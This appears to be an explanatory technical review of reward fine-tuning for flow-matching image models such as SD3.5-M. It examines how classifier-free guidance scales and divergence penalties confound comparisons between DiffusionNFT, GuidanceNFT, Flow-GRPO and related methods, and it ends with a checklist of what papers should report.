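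A divergence penalty and an accurate rollout velocity can't replace each other. In Luo's tests, all the methods had the same penalty strength, but the older ones still did badly on OCR with guidance. And an accurate rollout velocity doesn't limit how far the model moves over many rounds, because each round starts from the model that the previous round produced.

GuidanceNFT trains the guided sampler, but its divergence penalty does very little to keep that sampler close to the guided base. The penalty acts on the conditional branch, which is the prediction being trained, and its coefficient on SD3.5-M is 0.0001. At w = 4 with a frozen null branch, this is equivalent to a penalty on the guided prediction with a coefficient of about 0.000006.

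### Is iTDM's pretrained velocity guided?

Luo calls v_ref the frozen pretrained model but doesn't specify whether it includes guidance. The most natural reading is that v_θ and v_ref are both plain conditional predictions. On that reading, the penalty compares unguided predictions even when the rollouts use w = 4.5. If the null branch doesn't move, the squared shift in the guided velocity is about 20 times what the penalty measures. The penalty also misses any movement in the null branch. The formula for v* would likewise describe only the conditional branch, since guidance multiplies its reward term by 4.5.

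If both velocities were guided, the penalty would measure the shift that the sampler follows, and this problem would disappear. A third possibility is that the penalty pulls a conditional v_θ towards a guided v_ref. That would train guidance into the conditional branch, and sampling at w = 4.5 would then apply guidance a second time. The good image quality at that scale makes this unlikely, unless the penalty was too weak to have much effect.

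iTDM's unguided OCR run also fits an unguided reference better than a strongly guided one. Zhu and colleagues, who explicitly use a guided reference, reached an OCR accuracy of 0.92 at w = 1, with an HPSv2.1 score of 0.281 and an ImageReward of 0.87. iTDM had higher accuracy at w = 1, but its HPSv2.1 score was only 0.183. However, the two methods also differ in their losses and penalty strengths. Until the reference is known, it is safer not to read iTDM's penalty as a limit on the divergence of guided images.

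### The cost of guided training

Liu and colleagues timed unguided DiffusionNFT and GuidanceNFT on two H200 GPUs. With the GenEval reward, the median training iteration took 388 seconds for DiffusionNFT and 672 seconds for GuidanceNFT, or 1.73 times as long. With the three learned scores, the ratio was 1.77. Generating and scoring the guided rollouts accounts for about a quarter of the extra time on GenEval, and most of the rest comes from fitting the auxiliary network. These timings exclude the initial fitting stage before the main training.

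Luo calls the auxiliary network's overhead negligible and finds that iTDM reaches a given reward in fewer GPU-hours than the older methods. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the GuidanceNFT timings, because a method with slower iterations can still save time if it needs fewer of them. But Luo doesn't report the time per iteration, so the two overheads can't be compared directly.

Guidance may add more computation after training than during it, because it doubles the network evaluations for every image. Zhu and colleagues' guided reference is a compromise that preserves much of the guided base's quality without the extra computation of guided sampling. They also multiply each image's penalty by its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that training can change low-reward images more freely than high-reward ones.

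### Guidance that can't be switched off

Some models leave no choice between guided and unguided training. Model Guidance, a pretraining method from 2025, adds a multiple λ of the difference between the two branches to the conditional branch's training target. Under ideal training, the conditional branch learns a guided velocity with an effective scale of

w = 1/(1 − λ)

so λ = 0.75 gives w = 4. Setting the sampler's external guidance scale to 1 doesn't recover the unguided prediction, so standard DiffusionNFT still has a mismatched midpoint.

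Liu and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet model trained with Model Guidance. Its PickScore rose from 19.24 to 20.01 at the better of two saved DiffusionNFT checkpoints, and to 21.58 with GuidanceNFT. They found the same problem in ELF, a language model that generates text by flow matching and also has built-in guidance. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ELF tuned with DiffusionNFT answered 41.7% correctly at update 200 but only 12.2% at update 400. With GuidanceNFT, it reached 43.0% at update 500.

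A divergence penalty on these models' outputs automatically applies to guided predictions, as it does for FLUX.1-dev. FLUX.1-dev also takes the guidance scale w as an input. *iWAM* (2026), a paper on predicting actions with world models, describes a form of guidance-free training that varies w so that the network learns to take it as an input too. A reward-tuning method for such a model still has to match its midpoint to rollouts generated at the chosen scale, because changing w also changes the rollout velocity.

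## Reading comparisons in which guidance differs

Papers on reward fine-tuning often put guided and unguided models in the same table. The untuned SD3.5-M scores 0.24 on GenEval without guidance and 0.63 with it, so guidance can account for more of the difference between two rows than the training method does. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects published scores for Flow-GRPO and its variants in one table, with warnings about unequal training lengths and a PickScore on a different scale. Tables that mix guided and unguided models need a similar warning.

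### DiffusionNFT against Flow-GRPO

In the paper introducing DiffusionNFT, Zheng and colleagues report that it raised SD3.5-M's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 training iterations without guidance, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 with guidance after more than 5,000. Measured from the guided base model's score of 0.63, the two gains are similar, at 0.35 and 0.32. DiffusionNFT's full gain of 0.74 is measured from the unguided base model, and 0.39 of it only makes up for the missing guidance.

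| | DiffusionNFT | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance in training and evaluation | No | Yes |
| GenEval before tuning | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| GenEval after tuning | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Network evaluations per 40-step image | 40 | 80 |
| Penalty towards the frozen base model | No | Yes |

The last row follows the classification of the two methods in *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026). (The GuidanceNFT paper ran DiffusionNFT with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, which is close to no penalty.) Because the starting points and the penalties both differ, the headline scores don't show which method moved the model further from its reference.

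An appendix to the DiffusionNFT paper has a fairer comparison, in which Zheng and colleagues also started Flow-GRPO from the unguided base.

| Reward | Method | Iterations | Trained score | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.248 | 0.74 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.251 | 0.68 |
| OCR | Flow-GRPO | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.257* | 0.31* |
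| OCR | DiffusionNFT | 150 | 0.97 | 0.246* | 0.37* |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 23.62 | 0.295 | 1.17 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 2,000 | 24.03 | 0.315 | 1.29 |

*Evaluated with guidance.

The difference in final GenEval scores shrinks to 0.01, or roughly six of the benchmark's 553 prompts. DiffusionNFT was still faster, needing a quarter of the iterations on GenEval, half on PickScore and less than a sixth on OCR.

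The starred scores come from models trained on OCR alone. That training had damaged their other abilities, so Zheng and colleagues turned guidance on for every test except OCR, as they state in the caption. The OCR accuracy of 0.97 was therefore measured without guidance and the ImageReward of 0.37 with it, and a user can't get both at one setting. GuidanceNFT reports that guiding a similar model at w = 4 reduced its OCR accuracy from 0.97 to about 0.2.

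Zheng and colleagues also report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time across four tasks. If the Flow-GRPO runs used guidance, the second network evaluation it requires could have made them up to about twice as slow. Software may explain some of the remaining difference, since McAllister and colleagues found that the official Flow-GRPO code took 86% longer with 10-step rollouts than its computations required. Together, these two factors could explain a 3-fold speedup but not a 25-fold one.

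The comparison shows that SD3.5-M can get almost all of GenEval right without guidance, using half the sampling compute, and that DiffusionNFT gets there in fewer iterations, but it doesn't show that the images are better in general. Both unguided GenEval models score below the guided base model, which gets 0.279 on HPSv2.1 and 0.85 on ImageReward. Zheng and colleagues also tested the official guided Flow-GRPO model, which scored 0.274 and 1.06 on the same metrics. That model also had a penalty and a longer training run, so guidance may not explain all of its advantage over the unguided models.

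*V-GRPO* (2026) turns guidance off in both training and evaluation on SD3.5-M, so Flow-GRPO's unguided result of 0.97 is a better baseline for it than the guided 0.95.

### When guidance changes the ranking

Matching the guidance scale makes a comparison fair, but the winner at one scale may not win at another. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained FLUX2-9B, a larger image model, with five algorithms. The table gives each algorithm's final score, as a percentage, on GenEval2, a newer benchmark of the same kind.

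| Algorithm | No guidance | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 54.6 |
| Flow-CPS | 82.7 | 89.0 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| Flow-DPPO + CPS | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Flow-CPS, which changes how the sampler adds noise, ranks last without guidance and second with it, while Flow-GRPO drops from third to last. Flow-GRPO's 30-point drop could be due to one failed run, and the method works well on SD3.5-M, so this result doesn't establish that it generally does badly with guidance. Still, someone who tested only without guidance (w = 1) would see no benefit from Flow-CPS over Flow-GRPO.

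Even a paper that covers two guidance scales may not isolate the effect of guidance. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) trains SD3.5-M at w = 1 on a mixture of GenEval, ImageReward and PickScore, and at w = 4.5 on GenEval alone. The second setup allows a fair comparison with Flow-GRPO and other baselines, but any difference between the w = 1 and w = 4.5 models could come from either the reward or guidance.

Two results that both use guidance can also be mismatched if their guidance scales differ. Han and colleagues measured GenEval scores of 0.59 at w = 3 and 0.63 at w = 4.5 for the untuned SD3.5-M. At w = 3, their own method scored 0.84 and a version of DPO for flow models scored 0.81. This gap of 0.03 is smaller than the base model's change of 0.04 between the two scales, so comparing the methods at different scales could have hidden or reversed it.

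### Flow-GRPO's test of the penalty

The best-known evidence that a divergence penalty preserves image quality also comes from a single guidance scale. In the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 or 0.01, depending on the reward. Their GenEval models reached the same reward with and without the penalty, but the DeQA score was 4.01 with it and 2.77 without it. The equal reward makes the comparison much more informative, because if the unpenalised model had earned a higher reward, its worse images might only have meant that training had gone further.

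The paper doesn't state the guidance scale. The base model's GenEval score of 0.63 rules out w = 1 but doesn't distinguish w = 4 from w = 4.5, because *GuidanceNFT* reports 0.636 at w = 4. The most likely value is 4.5, which *SGA-Flow-GRPO* uses for its comparison with Flow-GRPO.

The value of β doesn't carry over to other guidance scales. How strongly a given β penalizes divergence depends on whether Flow-GRPO's penalty compares guided or conditional velocities, which is unclear. At w = 4.5 with a frozen null branch, this choice changes the penalty by a factor of about 20. A developer who copies β = 0.04 into an unguided run may therefore be applying a much stronger or weaker penalty, relative to the reward, than Liu and colleagues did.

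The finding about quality doesn't fully carry over either. A larger penalty lowered DeQA in Zheng, Wang and colleagues' unguided tests on Z-Image, the opposite of its effect in the Flow-GRPO experiment.

The quality of the reference can explain the difference, because guided SD3.5-M starts at a DeQA score of 4.07 and unguided Z-Image at 3.02. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the experiments used different models and algorithms, and the Z-Image models didn't reach equal rewards. Repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment at w = 1, with both models trained to the same GenEval score, would test this explanation directly.

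### The same training at three scales

McAllister and colleagues ran the cleanest published test of guidance in reward training. They repeated training and evaluation at w = 1, 2 and 4.5, replacing the conditional velocity with the guided one in both. They kept the reward, base model and number of sampling steps the same and used no divergence penalty.

They then evaluated saved models on benchmarks that were not part of the reward. OneIG-Bench measures how well images match their prompts and how varied they are, among other things. It used 1,120 prompts and HPSv2 used 3,200, both with four images per prompt.

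The large initial gap between the three models narrowed during training but didn't close. McAllister and colleagues report the same pattern for Flow-GRPO and for their own method. The remaining benefit of guidance was larger on CLIP model scores and OneIG-Bench's reasoning test than on HPSv2.

The narrowing gap suggests that reward tuning partly replaces guidance when each model trains at the guidance scale it will use. The gap would have stayed the same if guidance and tuning each added a fixed amount to the score, and it would have grown if guidance multiplied the gains from tuning. It likely narrowed because, with guidance on, the reward scores images that are already guided, so training has less left to improve.

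A limit on the scores could also shrink the gap, because a model that starts near the top has little room to improve. The best unguided model scored 84.25 out of 100 on OneIG-Bench's prompt agreement test, but the highest score any version of SD3.5-M could reach is unknown.

ImageReward scores from other experiments help show when the replacement happens. The table gives the guided score minus the unguided score, again with each tuned model trained and tested at the same scale. The Flow-GRPO column combines Zheng and colleagues' tests of the official guided models with their unguided reruns, and the iTDM column comes from Luo's experiments.

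| SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO | iTDM |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Tuned on GenEval | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Tuned on OCR | – | 1.95 |

The gap almost disappears after training on PickScore, which rewards both prompt agreement and visual quality, but widens after training on OCR, which rewards only correct text in the image. This fits the earlier evidence that a reward replaces guidance only as far as it measures what guidance provides. The Flow-GRPO column is the weaker evidence because its guided and unguided models came from separate training runs of different lengths. The unguided Flow-GRPO model also has no usable OCR entry, because Zheng and colleagues tested its ImageReward with guidance.

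These results are compatible with the failures that occur when someone adds guidance after unguided training. In those cases the reward never scored a guided image, so nothing in training discouraged changes that guidance would exaggerate.

In McAllister and colleagues' comparison at equal diversity, the unguided tuned model produced more detailed images. Matching diversity is useful because reward tuning and guidance can both raise scores by narrowing the range of images, so a comparison at unequal diversity may only show which narrowed it more. In one example, a cat wearing ski goggles in the snow, the tuned model without guidance matched the guided base model in diversity and prompt agreement and still showed more detail. Turning guidance on during tuning as well simplified the images.

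Reward tuning can thus improve prompt agreement with the same loss of variety as guidance, but less loss of detail. The judgement about detail is based on looking at the images, and no score in the comparison measures detail directly.

The three-scale test ran each model only at its own training scale, so it can't show what happens when a user changes the scale. It also used no penalty and didn't report divergence, so it can't show how far each model moved from its starting point. The unguided model started well behind the guided ones, so it probably moved further.

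### What a paper should state

The following list is the author's inference from these cases, not a published standard. A paper that compares reward-tuned models should state:

1. The training scale and the evaluation scale for every row, including the untuned model, and which convention they use. If one row mixes scales, as the OCR rows above do, the table should mark the affected scores.
2. Whether the divergence compares guided or conditional predictions, separately for the tuned model and the reference. The value of β means little without this, or without the weighting of the steps.
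3. Whether training can change the null branch, and whether the sampler takes its null prediction from the tuned model or the base model.
4. Diversity at matched reward. McAllister and colleagues' method reduced variety faster per epoch than Flow-GRPO, but it also raised the reward faster. At equal reward, the two methods had lost about the same amount of variety.
5. Results for a small grid of training and evaluation scales, with the untuned model as one row.

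The GenEval scores in the GuidanceNFT paper fill most of such a grid:

| SD3.5-M | Evaluated at w = 1 | Evaluated at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.283 | 0.636 |
| Trained at w = 1 (DiffusionNFT) | 0.855 | 0.565 |
| Trained at w = 4 (GuidanceNFT) | – | 0.877 |

The choice of training scale matters a great deal to anyone who changes the scale later. Comparing only models evaluated at their own training scale, which gives 0.855 and 0.877, would hide the drop to 0.565 when the scale changes. Filling the empty cell would show whether a model trained with guidance still works without it, and could expose errors in the two branches that cancel at w = 4. Ideally, both tuned rows would also use the same algorithm.

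Extra columns take little compute. Based on McAllister and colleagues' timings on an H200 GPU, 200 epochs of their unguided training take about 88 GPU-hours. Generating all 4,480 OneIG-Bench images with guidance would take about 80 minutes, or 1.5% of that. Each extra row requires a full training run, so researchers with a small compute budget could train at one scale and still evaluate at three.
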